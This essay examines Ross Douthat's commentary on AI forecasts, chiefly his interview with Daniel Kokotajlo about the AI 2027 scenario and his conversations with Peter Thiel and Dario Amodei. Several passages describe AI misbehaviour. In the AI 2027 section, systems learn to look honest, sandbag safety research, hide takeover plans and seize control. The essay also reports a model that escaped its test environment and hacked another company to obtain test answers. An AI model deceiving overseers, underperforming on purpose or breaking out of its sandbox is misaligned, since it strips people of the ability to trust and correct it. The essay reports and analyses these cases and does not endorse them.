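# Ross Douthat on AI, religion and the forecasts of superintelligence

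## Who is Ross Douthat, and does he expect human-level AI soon?

Ross Douthat (born 1979) is an American conservative writer who was an opinion columnist at The New York Times for seventeen years and is now a correspondent for the CBS News program "60 Minutes". He grew up in New Haven, Connecticut. His family moved from the Episcopal Church to Pentecostalism and then to Catholicism, and he became Catholic at 17. The Times hired him from The Atlantic in 2009, and in 2025 he began hosting its podcast "Interesting Times". He usually writes about religion, the Republican Party and the condition of rich societies. Bill McCormick, a Jesuit writing in *Ross Douthat and the case for the Catholic lay intellectual* (2026), thinks Douthat's main achievement has been to show that Catholicism is still an intellectually serious way of understanding the world.

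Two of his books are relevant to his views on artificial intelligence. In "The Decadent Society" (2020) he argued that the United States and other wealthy countries had stagnated. He used "decadence" narrowly, to mean slow growth, gridlocked institutions, falling birth rates and a repetitive culture in a society that remains rich and technically advanced. He dated the change to roughly the time of the Apollo moon landings and argued that computing and communications have advanced rapidly since then, while most other technology has improved slowly. He thought a decadent society could last a long time without collapsing. In "Believe" (2025) he argued for religious faith.

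Douthat joined "60 Minutes" in July 2026, two months after a purge of the program's staff under CBS's new editor-in-chief, Bari Weiss. *60 Minutes hires new lineup including Ross Douthat, Norah O'Donnell* (Jocelyn Noveck, Associated Press, 2026) lists him among the new contributors, while *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (CBS News, 2026) calls him a correspondent. *Douthat Moves to TV* (2026), a post on the political blog Outside the Beltway, complained that the program had hired an opinion columnist when it needed an investigative reporter. On AI the complaint has some force, because Douthat has no technical training and depends on what other people tell him. He acknowledges this weakness and built his best-known column on AI around it.

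### The terms of the argument

"Human-level AI" usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Covering that full range is the hard part. A program that beats every living chess player but can do nothing else is not AGI. Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

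Some forecasters expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI research is intellectual work. Once AI systems can do that research, they can design better systems, which do the research faster and design still better ones. An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration in AI progress that would begin at that point. One of the main disputes in the field is whether it would take months or decades, or stall for lack of computer chips.

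Misalignment is a gap between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers meant it to have. It can arise because developers train these systems by rewarding some behavior and discouraging other behavior, rather than writing in goals line by line. A system may therefore learn to do whatever earned the reward instead of what the developers had in mind. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but people could lose control of a superintelligent one.

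A person can consistently expect AGI but doubt the explosion, or expect enormous economic change from systems that never reach AGI. Douthat encountered all of these ideas together in May 2025, when he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes a path to superintelligence within a few years. In a newsletter that week, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025), he gave readers three reasons to take the forecast seriously, which falls short of saying he believed it.

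### Europe in the early 1500s

Douthat explains his uncertainty most fully in the column *Pay More Attention to A.I.*, which the Times published on 31 January 2026 and a regional newspaper reprinted as *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*. He had been reading "Conquistadores", Fernando Cervantes' history of the Spanish in the Americas, and was struck by the short period after Columbus when Europeans knew that something lay across the ocean but didn't know what the discovery meant.

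He begins by noting that the "Indies" might have been a self-contained group of islands, the gateway to India and China, an unknown continent or a realm of myth. Spain might gain a modest edge in trade, become a superpower, or set off a prophesied chain of events ending in the return of Christ. Europeans at home could judge among these possibilities only by reading dispatches from explorers, who had every reason to exaggerate because promising reports brought in money for the next voyage.

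Douthat compares himself to that European. He is "a noncoder without a tech background", lives far from the San Francisco Bay Area, and has informants who contradict one another. He sorts them by how big they think the discovery is.

Some describe AI as revolutionary but ultimately comparable to the internet, much as a traveler in 1500 might have reported that the Indies were islands like the Canaries or the Azores, only larger and more profitable. Others expect a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, like a traveler promising whole continents beyond the Caribbean, with empires rising and falling according to who settled where. The most radical expect humanity to merge with its machines or be killed by them. Douthat compares this group to Juan Ponce de León, who according to legend searched for the Fountain of Youth, because they believe AI will bring ordinary human history to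 an end.

Douthat notes that the middle view, the continental reading, was right about the Americas. The Age of Discovery remade the world "without changing the fundamentals of human existence", and it produced plenty of speculative bubbles. But nobody could have been certain of that in 1500, and he does not conclude that the middle view must be right about AI too. He considers the present case more urgent because the full meaning of the New World took decades or centuries to emerge, while AI is moving much faster, so choices made now could have effects that last a very long time.

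Douthat says he cannot tell readers what the right decisions are. He asks them only to shift some of their attention from the headlines about Donald Trump, immigration enforcement, Iran and the Epstein files to the news about AI. He proposes no law and does not tell anyone to change jobs or move money.

### Attention or a probability?

The comparison works as an argument for following AI, even without an estimate of which reading is correct. Following AI is worthwhile if the chance that one of the larger readings is true, multiplied by the value of understanding it early, is greater than the value of the time it takes. An hour a week is so little compared with an industrial revolution that the chance can be quite low, so Douthat only has to show that it is not close to zero.

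Other decisions depend on the actual probability. A student choosing a career, or a legislator deciding whether to slow down AI development, may have to give up a lot for the same uncertain benefit, so it matters whether the chance is one in fifty or one in two. The New World comparison can't be used to estimate that chance, because it is a single case and Douthat chose it knowing how it came out. The people who expected only islands and the people who expected magic were both wrong, which makes a middle position seem natural before anyone has examined the evidence about AI. If he had started from supersonic passenger flight, which enthusiasts promised would bring a new age of travel but which became a luxury on a few routes, the same reasoning about interested witnesses would have favored the people who expected little.

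The point about witnesses also weakens his conclusion more than he acknowledges, because if explorers systematically exaggerate, a sensible European discounts their reports. Douthat mentions that expectations in the industry cooled during 2025 and that the "hype cycle" returned in early 2026 with a new version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. To anyone who still thinks it is all hype, he offers Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) talked to one another, debated consciousness, invented religions and discussed hiding things from humans. This is weak evidence, because systems that have learned from vast quantities of human writing, including forum quarrels and science fiction, would produce such conversations whether or not any thought or intention lay behind them. Moltbook supports his claim that AI is strange but does little to show how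 large its effects will be.

There are better ways to find out. Anyone can try the models on work they know well, and researchers outside the companies test them, whereas a European in 1500 could not easily visit America. The comparison also breaks down because public opinion had no effect on the size of the Americas, while how far AI goes depends partly on what companies choose to build and what governments permit. Public attention can therefore change the outcome as well as track it, which strengthens Douthat's plea.

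The essayist Freddie deBoer attacked Douthat's plea in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* He argued that the media had talked about little besides AI for more than three years, and that if AI really does change human life forever, nobody will need persuading that it has. He is right about the volume of coverage, and his test is fair for anyone who claims the transformation is already complete. But it mostly fails as a reply to Douthat, who is writing about the period before the change is obvious. The importance of the Americas also became obvious eventually, but by then people had already made the early decisions, some of them disastrous.

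### Which readings he rules out

He became a little more definite in the weeks after the column. In *How Fast Can A.I. Change the Workplace?* (14 February 2026), he wrote that nobody could look at current models and conclude that they "can't eventually replace a lot of human jobs". He left open whether people inside the industry were right about the speed, and whether the result would be a fundamental change in human employment or a reshuffling of who does what. In another column, *The left need sharper AI politics*, he again asked readers to pay attention to AI and criticized left-wing writers who dismiss what the systems can do.

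By February he had dropped the idea that AI is mostly flimflam. He was weighing whether it would be something like the internet or something like the Industrial Revolution, and he neither endorsed nor dismissed the radical view. He had already been acting on a version of this thinking for a while. In January 2025 he explained to the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think* (2025), why he was publishing a fantasy novel online before AI could transform creative writing.

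Douthat's view of AI is compatible with "The Decadent Society", even though the book argues that technological progress slowed down half a century ago. Its thesis describes a period rather than a law, and the book closes by considering how decadence might end, with a renaissance among the possibilities. Douthat also never held that technology had stopped affecting people. In his last Times column, which Outside the Beltway quoted at length, he faulted the elites of the Obama years for being "unprepared for the darker effects of technological change".

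The three readings of AI have different consequences for the stagnation thesis. The internet arrived in the middle of the period that Douthat calls decadent and did not end it, so AI with an effect of about the same size would not refute his argument. A second Industrial Revolution would end the period, and on the radical reading the question of stagnation hardly matters any more. The thesis also gives him a reason to separate what AI can do from how quickly it spreads. Diffusion, as economists call this spread, can lag well behind the technology, and a long lag is plausible in a country with gridlocked institutions and an aging population. Someone who accepts the argument of the 2020 book can therefore grant that the machines are able to do the work and still doubt the timetable, which is roughly Douthat's position in the February column.

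Douthat is probably biased both for and against predictions of an AI revolution. He argues that society is stagnant, and a real AI revolution would make that thesis outdated. But he also dislikes the stagnation and has long wanted it to end, so he may be too ready to believe that it has.

### The "narrow window"

Douthat closed his first "60 Minutes" broadcast, on 13 September 2026, with a warning about AI. David Gilmour's *Ross Douthat Delivers Dire AI Warning to Close Out 60 Minutes Debut* (2026) gives the text. Douthat said that no story loomed larger than AI and listed three recent events: an AI system had solved in 88 hours a mathematical problem that had resisted people for almost a century, other AI systems had broken into companies on their own, and a researcher had quit a major AI firm with a warning that the technology could wipe out the human race. He told viewers that they did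 not have to believe "that prophecy", but that they should believe humanity may have "a narrow window this year, not the next 10" to make AI safe. AV Club's *Ross Douthat gets the Andy Rooney spot in first episode* (2026) reported the same wording.

This is better evidence than Moltbook. The mathematical result bears directly on what AI can do, and the break-ins bear on whether people can control it. The resignation is again testimony, but the researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and no longer had a venture to raise money for.

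In January Douthat had said that he could not name the right decisions, but by September he was putting a date on them. A window for making AI safe can only be closing if systems will soon be powerful enough that their misalignment is hard to correct, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that AI is another internet. But he hedged with "may", did not say what would close the window, and left unclear whether "this year" meant the three and a half months left on the calendar or the next twelve months. He gave no date for AGI and no probability of it. He seems to think human-level AI could come soon enough to demand action now, but he has not predicted that it will.

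Eight weeks later he had the chance to ask the president about the matter. CBS News's *Donald Trump, the 2026 post-midterm elections interview* (2026) lists artificial intelligence among the subjects of the conversation, which the network broadcast on 8 November. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that one question was whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump replied that the dangers were manageable. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, so long as regulation did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China.

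## What did Douthat accept and dispute in Daniel Kokotajlo's AI 2027 forecast?

Trump's worry about coming second to China also pushes governments toward disaster in *AI 2027*, the forecast Douthat had discussed on his podcast eighteen months earlier. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, which the Times ran on 15 May 2025, Douthat questioned its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, about how fast the change would come and how it would end. Douthat took the ending seriously as a possibility, and his doubts were mostly about the speed.

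Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher and later worked on governance at OpenAI. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote detailed internal reports there on how the race to AGI might unfold, and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in 2025, recounted that he put millions of dollars of his equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI. He told Douthat that the company was not on course to work out how to control a superintelligence or how to put that control in democratic hands.

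### From automated coding to two endings

The forecast starts with programming because AI companies want to automate the work that speeds up their own research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that by March 2027 has a system able to do anything its best programmer can do, faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. But research on better training methods goes only about four times faster, because the company still needs computer chips to test each idea, and adding programmers doesn't give it more chips.

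AI 2027 puts the bigger jump in August 2027, when AI also takes over choosing which experiments to run. By September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of progress on its methods every week, and by December it has a superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Douthat that he already thought 2028 more likely than 2027, and Douthat welcomed "an extra year of human civilization". Kokotajlo and his co-authors later added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their medians (the dates by which they gave it even odds) were somewhat later.

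In AI 2027, OpenBrain's systems become misaligned during training. The company rewards impressive research and adds some honesty training, but it can only penalize the lies it catches, so the systems learn to look honest. Kokotajlo compared them to a call-center worker who seems to want to solve the customer's problem but may care more about covering himself because of how the company pays.

In September 2027 the company finds that adding random noise to its newest system improves its work on some safety research, as if the system had been doing that work badly on purpose. Tests of its internal activity also pick up signs of deception and takeover plans, although such tests can give false alarms. In the interview Kokotajlo placed the resulting decision in the third quarter of 2027, but AI 2027 places it in October, after a whistleblower has leaked the evidence to The New York Times.

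OpenBrain can choose an easy fix or a thorough one. The easy fix hides the problem, and later systems deceive people more skillfully. Governments and companies see no more warning signs and give AI systems more control of the economy and the military, until the systems have enough physical power to stop pretending and kill everyone. With the thorough fix, the company slows down and the systems stay under human control and produce enormous wealth, but hardly anyone has a job in this version either. Douthat pointed out that earlier waves of automation had freed people for new work, and Kokotajlo answered that AGI could do the new work too.

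### The robot plumber

Douthat had just watched a video of advanced robots struggling to open a refrigerator door. He asked whether plumbers and electricians would really lose their jobs as well, and Kokotajlo said yes, because superintelligences would be designing the robots. Douthat said he was skeptical "not of the ultimate scenario, per se, but of the timeline". He had written about zoning and knew that even a perfectly designed factory needs land and supply chains, which people would still control. He bet on five to ten years between the design of a robot plumber and its mass production.

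Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected it to go much faster. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose superintelligent advisers can transform the economy in one year if he cuts the red tape, or in ten if he doesn't, while China faces the same choice. In the scenario, the government sets up special economic zones with no red tape. He also pointed to the Second World War, when the United States turned car factories into bomber factories within a couple of years. He thought converting car factories to make robots might take six months to a year with superintelligences in charge.

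Kokotajlo explained the estimate more fully to 80,000 Hours, guessing that superintelligences could go about five times faster than the wartime pace. He argued that Elon Musk seems to build factories perhaps twice as fast as other very capable industrialists, so human managers have not reached any natural limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That gives a factor of four, which he rounded up to "maybe" five. He said the first factories would not need robots, since a superintelligence could coach unskilled workers through their phones, telling them which part goes where.

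The weak point is the factor of five. Musk's record shows how much good management can speed things up, but any building project also has to wait for concrete, machine tools and electricity, and better management removes only some of that delay. The wartime factories also made aircraft that engineers already knew how to build. But Douthat had no calculation behind his estimate of five to ten years. He said he was going by past experience, all of which comes from economies run by people.

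Kokotajlo's other reply was that the difference might not matter much. Even if the robot economy took five years to build instead of one, people would have no reason to use the extra time if the systems spent those years telling the White House and the companies what they wanted to hear. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow construction is enough to keep us safe, but it undervalues the delay. The systems in the scenario have to wait until they no longer need people, so every extra year of construction is a year in which someone could still switch them off. OpenBrain found its first evidence of deception within weeks. Five years would give people many more chances to find some, though the systems would also be getting better at hiding it.

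### His other objections

Douthat also doubted that people would want the robots. He conceded that the best AI models might already beat a human research assistant in some respects, but he intended to keep hiring a human. He said a robot plumber might never be much better than an ordinary one, and he thought preferences like his could slow things down wherever AI wasn't "immediately 200 percent better". Kokotajlo said only that this was hard to predict. Douthat's objection is strong against rapid job losses but much weaker against the intelligence explosion, because OpenBrain automates its own research and doesn't need customers to agree to it.

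Douthat cited a Times report that newer AI models had improved at math and physics but also hallucinated more, meaning they made up more false statements. He suggested that such trade-offs might limit how far the technology could go. Kokotajlo agreed that most hallucinations are simple mistakes. He used the word "lies" only when there was evidence that a system had the right answer and gave a false one anyway. He was almost pleased that such lies were already happening, because companies had a couple of years to work on them while the stakes were low, but he worried that they might fix the symptoms without fixing the cause.

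Douthat then argued that governments are bad at regulating dangers nobody has yet experienced, so a person who wanted limits on AI might, "in an odd way", hope for an accident in which an AI system running a safety procedure makes a mistake and people die. Kokotajlo agreed about governments but worried that there would be no second chance after an AI takeover, and that the small warnings available, such as a chatbot lying about a link, help researchers but don't frighten legislators.

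A larger warning came in 2026, when an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to its test. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that July, Kokotajlo said that nothing in his scenario for 2026 had been so egregious. He also said that government was doing better than he had expected, mainly because the Trump administration had proved willing to fight Anthropic. That willingness is poor evidence that such warnings move governments, and Douthat's rule may well hold.

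Douthat also asked how much power intelligence brings. An AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than the best advertising agency is impressive, he said, but this wouldn't give it control of a democracy. Kokotajlo completely agreed and said that he and his colleagues had gone through the skills case by case, asking what each would be worth in the real world. Douthat's question is probably the most important in the interview, and it has no good answer yet. *AI 2027* compares forecasting the later part of its story to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

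### Who would be in charge

The happier ending also troubled Douthat, who thought it was hardly compatible with representative democracy because a small group of AI experts would share power with a small group of people in Washington. Kokotajlo said it was "a bit worse than that", because the experts would not necessarily have any say. Power would belong to whoever controlled the one to three "armies" of superintelligences. At first that would be the chief executives of the companies that built them, and then probably the president as well.

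Kokotajlo argued that even dictators need their people. If a ruler treats them badly enough, they leave or the economy collapses, and his country falls behind freer ones. That restraint disappears once AI systems and robots produce the wealth and fight the wars. Solving misalignment would not remove this problem, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey a tyrant. But Kokotajlo did not think the result was inevitable. The United States has a powerful army that does not rule the country, because other institutions limit what its commanders can do, and he thought Congress could build similar checks for AI.

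Finally, Douthat asked what the people building AI hope for. Kokotajlo answered that they definitely expect machines to supersede the human race, meaning that superintelligences would run everything while people sat back and enjoyed the proceeds. He thought few of them wanted to merge with the machines. Douthat had the impression that some in the industry regard concern for human survival as a prejudice in favor of one's own species, and would be content if humanity died out and its AI colonized the galaxy. Kokotajlo confirmed that some people think this. Neither man could say how many, and Kokotajlo had just warned that what AI leaders say is an unreliable guide to what they think.

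### Three reasons to take it seriously

The day after the interview, Douthat told his newsletter readers that he was not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska. His first reason for taking the forecast seriously anyway was that AI had kept outstripping expectations, and that aggressive predictions, including one Kokotajlo made in 2021, had been better guides than cautious ones. He concluded that readers should be open to "high strangeness, sudden rupture and existential risk". His point about expectations has held up well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following eighteen months and found that expert forecasters of world events, AI researchers and the general public had all underestimated the pace of progress. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and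 only slightly so. But a good record of predicting what AI systems can do is weaker evidence about whether they will seize power, because forecasts of that have not yet been tested.

Douthat's second reason was that slower progress would still bring milder forms of the same two problems: a growing sense of human obsolescence and a possible great disaster when AI systems get out of control. This is the most robust of his three reasons because it doesn't depend on Kokotajlo's dates. It is also the vaguest, since a "milder" disaster could be almost anything short of extinction.

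His third reason was that many of the rich and powerful people running the AI industry share these radical visions, so the visions matter even if they are deluded. That makes the forecast worth knowing about, but it isn't a reason to believe it. Kokotajlo conceded to 80,000 Hours that the company leaders' statements might contain a lot of marketing hype, but insisted that many researchers inside and outside the companies believed them.

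### The race with China

In *AI 2027*, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 and is only two months behind when the company has to decide what to do about its deceptive system. That gap is decisive because OpenBrain cannot stop for half a year to investigate without falling behind, as it might be able to with a longer lead.

This part of the forecast has done badly so far. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, reviewed the scenario in the summer of 2026. The scenario had Beijing merging its AI companies into a single national effort by about then, but the reviewers saw no sign of this. They put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones, close to the six months they had predicted for mid-2026. Kokotajlo now also thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so China would slow down if the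 United States did. If he is right, the president in his scenario has much less reason to hurry.

But a race can begin because one side believes there is one. Trump's answer to Douthat about China was close to what Kokotajlo had expected a president to think.

### What has happened to the dates

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had pushed back his median estimate for fully automated coding to late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, partly because the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months. Coding counts as fully automated here once an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

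The group has also graded its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The summer review gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Although this is a self-assessment, the result is not especially flattering. It agrees with Todd's finding that the most aggressive forecasters predicted progress a little too fast, while nearly everyone else predicted it too slow.

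The AI Futures Project offers a simple calculation of when coding might be fully automated. In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, a gain of 1 over a normal productivity of 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to programmers working at 20 times their normal speed, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

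The answer depends heavily on the starting figures. Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, and the group estimates that their surveys imply a doubling time of about three and a half months. With those numbers, the same calculation gives about nine months, ending in the first half of 2027. A study by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found a speed-up of at most 1.2 times, which moves the date to 2029. METR thought its figure was too low, however, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

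AI's research judgment may be ahead of the forecast. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's January 2027 system judges which experiments are worth running only as well as a scientist in the bottom quarter of the company's staff. In preliminary tests cited in the summer review, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at this, at least on tasks where the testers could check the answer. The scenario's first steps have come roughly in the predicted order, with coding somewhat late and research judgment apparently early, but the intelligence explosion it predicts next has not happened.

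Researchers still dispute how likely an intelligence explosion is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that in November 2026 Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance of one before 2029, leading to AI more competent than any human expert. The AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent and gave 2040 as his median for full automation. Patel adds that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which would be a return to his original date. Erdil still agreed with Kokotajlo that society needs a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it is going to need a treaty.

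### From forecast to plan

By then Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". Like *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but it describes what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

He told 80,000 Hours that the agreement would ban rapid intelligence explosions and make companies publish how they train their models. Other companies and countries could then catch up, which would keep power from concentrating in one place. To guard against cheating, each side must be able to destroy the other's new data centers, because if the deal collapsed, both would have far more chips and could race even faster. One proposal is to build the data centers in third countries, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where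 an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

The plan addresses several of Douthat's worries. It tries to prevent the concentration of power as well as a takeover, and it replaces his accidental delays with a deliberate one. Its weakness, which Douthat identified in 2025, is that two governments would have to accept severe limits before the catastrophe those limits are meant to prevent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of the governments doing something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even if they did, Kokotajlo thought the chance of total catastrophe would still be roughly 15 percent.

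## What did he ask Peter Thiel and Dario Amodei about humanity's future?

Any plan to slow AI down depends partly on the people who fund and build it, and Kokotajlo had confirmed to Douthat that some of them would not mind if machines replaced humanity. Douthat later interviewed Peter Thiel and Dario Amodei, two of the most powerful people in the industry. Thiel, his guest in June 2025, is an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and paid for much of JD Vance's Senate campaign. Amodei, his guest in February 2026, runs Anthropic. Douthat wanted to know whether they want humans to survive and stay in charge. Both said they did, but Thiel hesitated first, and Amodei admitted that a good future might be hard to tell from a bad one.

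### Thiel on stagnation and AI

In Interesting Times' *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2025), Thiel restated a thesis close to that of "The Decadent Society". He said that ships, trains, cars and planes kept getting faster from about 1750 to 1970, up to Concorde and the Apollo missions. As one example of the slowdown since then, he said dementia research had hardly progressed in decades. Thiel considers the slowdown dangerous because modern institutions depend on growth, and without it, people who expected their children to do better than they did turn against their society.

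Thiel blames the stagnation on a change in culture. Woodstock began three weeks after the moon landing, and he says that is when "the hippies won" and Western countries started to prefer safety to progress. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, accepts that growth slowed in the 1970s but finds this explanation ridiculous. He points out that Nixon won, and that the stagnation continued even after Reagan and Thatcher cut taxes and regulation much as Thiel would like. This is a good reply to anyone who blames stagnation on left-wing governments. It is weaker against Thiel's complaints about particular industries, since new drugs and nuclear reactors still needed slow and expensive approval under conservative governments.

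Thiel had modest expectations for AI, which he thought was about as important as the internet in the late 1990s. He guessed that the internet had added perhaps one percentage point a year to economic growth for ten or fifteen years. He doubted that superintelligence would end the stagnation by itself, because the world already had plenty of very clever people and he thought conformity was a bigger obstacle than a lack of intelligence. Douthat suggested that AI might even make things worse by producing endless acceptable films and ideas. Thiel agreed that this was possible but wanted to go ahead with AI because he saw no other technology that might restore growth.

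The comparison with the internet now seems to understate what AI can do. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' software. The internet never did the work of its engineers. But Thiel was estimating growth, and he could still be right about that if AI spreads slowly.

### "Should the human race survive?"

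Douthat said that many people in AI seem to hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine. He asked Thiel whether this was fantasy, hype to raise money or something to worry about. Thiel said only "Um, yeah." When Douthat said he assumed Thiel would "prefer the human race to endure", Thiel began several replies without finishing any. Douthat remarked on the long hesitation and asked directly whether the human race should survive. Thiel said "Yes", then added that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems".

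The problems Thiel meant were the limits of the human body, above all death. He wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. He objected that transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, isn't ambitious enough, because Christianity promises to transform the soul as well. Douthat replied that Christians expect that transformation to come through God's grace, and that anyone who attempts it on their own with machines will probably end up as a character in a dystopia.

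The pause quickly became a joke online, as Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being The 'Antichrist'?* (2025) records. Heer took it as a sign that billionaires are sick of their own species and want to escape it. Mike Brock, a former technology executive, argued in Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* that Thiel was treating human extinction as an abstract puzzle and weighing its merits. Both infer a great deal from a few seconds of silence. Thiel's remarks afterward are better evidence, and they suggest that he hesitated because he wants people to survive but doesn't want them to stay as they are. He would probably count immortal people with rebuilt bodies and minds as the human race, but Douthat might not, so Thiel's "yes" may not mean that he wants humanity to survive in the sense Douthat intended.

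### The Antichrist as a safety regulator

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a ruler who opposes Christ and dominates the world before the end of history. Thiel thought that books about the Antichrist fail to explain why people would give him so much power. His answer was that the Antichrist would talk constantly about existential risks, dangers such as nuclear war or runaway AI that could destroy humanity. Frightened people would conclude that only a world government could protect them. To stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, that government would have to watch every computer. Nobody would be left outside it to resist. Thiel quoted "peace and safety", from St. Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, as the Antichrist's slogan.

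Thiel said that a mad scientist might have taken over the world in the seventeenth century, but that today it was "far more likely to be Greta Thunberg", the Swedish climate activist. Douthat objected that Thunberg was on a boat in the Mediterranean, protesting against Israel.

Thiel is right that fear can lead people to accept powers they would otherwise refuse, and strict control of AI could involve a lot of surveillance. His argument is weak where it moves from international rules to a single ruler. Governments have feared nuclear war since the 1940s and have signed treaties and accepted inspections without forming a world government. Thiel mentioned that much of the world defers to the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines, but other countries do this by choice and can stop.

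Thiel has since developed the theory in private lectures in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville. When he reached Rome, Fortune (2026) still considered the Douthat interview his most notable public statement of it. In San Francisco, according to The Week's *Religion*, he called critics of technology "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants to prevent human-level AI, alongside Thunberg. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, discusses an essay that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal First Things. Lichtenberg finds the theology serious but notes that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. Thiel's argument could be correct even if it is convenient for him, so Lichtenberg's other objection is better. He argues that if everyone who regulates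 AI is helping the Antichrist, nobody can debate in good faith whether a particular rule is good.

Douthat has a different idea of the Antichrist. In January 2025 he told Cowen that he might define it as "comprehensive global rule by a singular power dedicated to a false view of reality", which doesn't mention safety or regulation. He was less worried than Thiel because, he said, powers resembling this had appeared briefly in recent years and then collapsed when rivals pushed back. His example was Barack Obama, who could have been elected president of the world for six months in 2008 but was a normal politician with normal enemies six months into his presidency.

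He also told Cowen that the most extreme fears about powerful AI are "effectively a theory of the Antichrist". In that theory the tyrant is the AI itself, whereas Thiel suspects the people who warn against AI. The misaligned superintelligence in *AI 2027* fits Douthat's definition well, since it deceives everyone about its aims and ends up controlling the whole world. In January 2025 Douthat saw no evidence of such a power.

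### Did Douthat press him?

*Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, published in the newsletter The Nerd Reich, accused Douthat of asking easy questions and letting Thiel repeat lines from earlier interviews. It listed questions Douthat should have asked, including several about Vance and about Curtis Yarvin, a writer Thiel has funded who wants to replace American democracy with a monarchy. These are real omissions, but the interview did go beyond religion, with about ten minutes on Thiel's political history and whether Trump had lived up to Thiel's expectations.

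Douthat also reminded Thiel of his investments in AI, military technology and Palantir, and said that a ruler who used fear to impose order would perhaps be using "the tools that you are building". He suggested that such a ruler might halt all further progress but keep Palantir. He asked Thiel whether it would be ironic if the man who worried publicly about the Antichrist accidentally hastened his arrival. Thiel answered that there were many scenarios and that he obviously didn't think he was doing that. Douthat said he didn't think so either, and turned to how the world might come to accept permanent authoritarian rule.

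The Nerd Reich concedes that this question came "close to the mark". Douthat did challenge Thiel, despite the charge that he never did, but he gave up too soon. He had asked about an accident, and what Thiel thinks he is doing has no bearing on whether he might cause one. Douthat could usefully have asked next what stops a future government from using Palantir's software in this way. Smiley (2026), who attended the Nashville lectures, thought in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that Thiel had made himself a leading candidate for the role, partly because he has the technology to help a state watch its citizens.

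### Amodei's country of geniuses

The Times published Douthat's interview with Amodei, *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, on 12 February 2026. Douthat introduced it by asking whether the lords of artificial intelligence were on the side of the human race. He and Amodei discussed two of Amodei's essays, the hopeful "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) and the darker "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026).

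Amodei imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works much faster than a person. But he expects diminishing returns to intelligence. A smarter biologist still has to wait for cells to grow and for patients in a trial to respond, and can't deduce data that nobody has collected. Amodei therefore expects AI to fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten years, which is still much slower than the most radical predictions. He and Thiel agree that intelligence is not enough, though Thiel mostly blames timid institutions.

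Thiel and Amodei differ widely about economic growth. Amodei has suggested that 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. At 10 percent, an economy more than quadruples in fifteen years. Thiel's extra percentage point a year would leave it only about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

Amodei has also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The two forecasts can both be true, because companies can produce far more while hiring far fewer beginners. In that case, most of the new wealth would go to whoever owns the machines.

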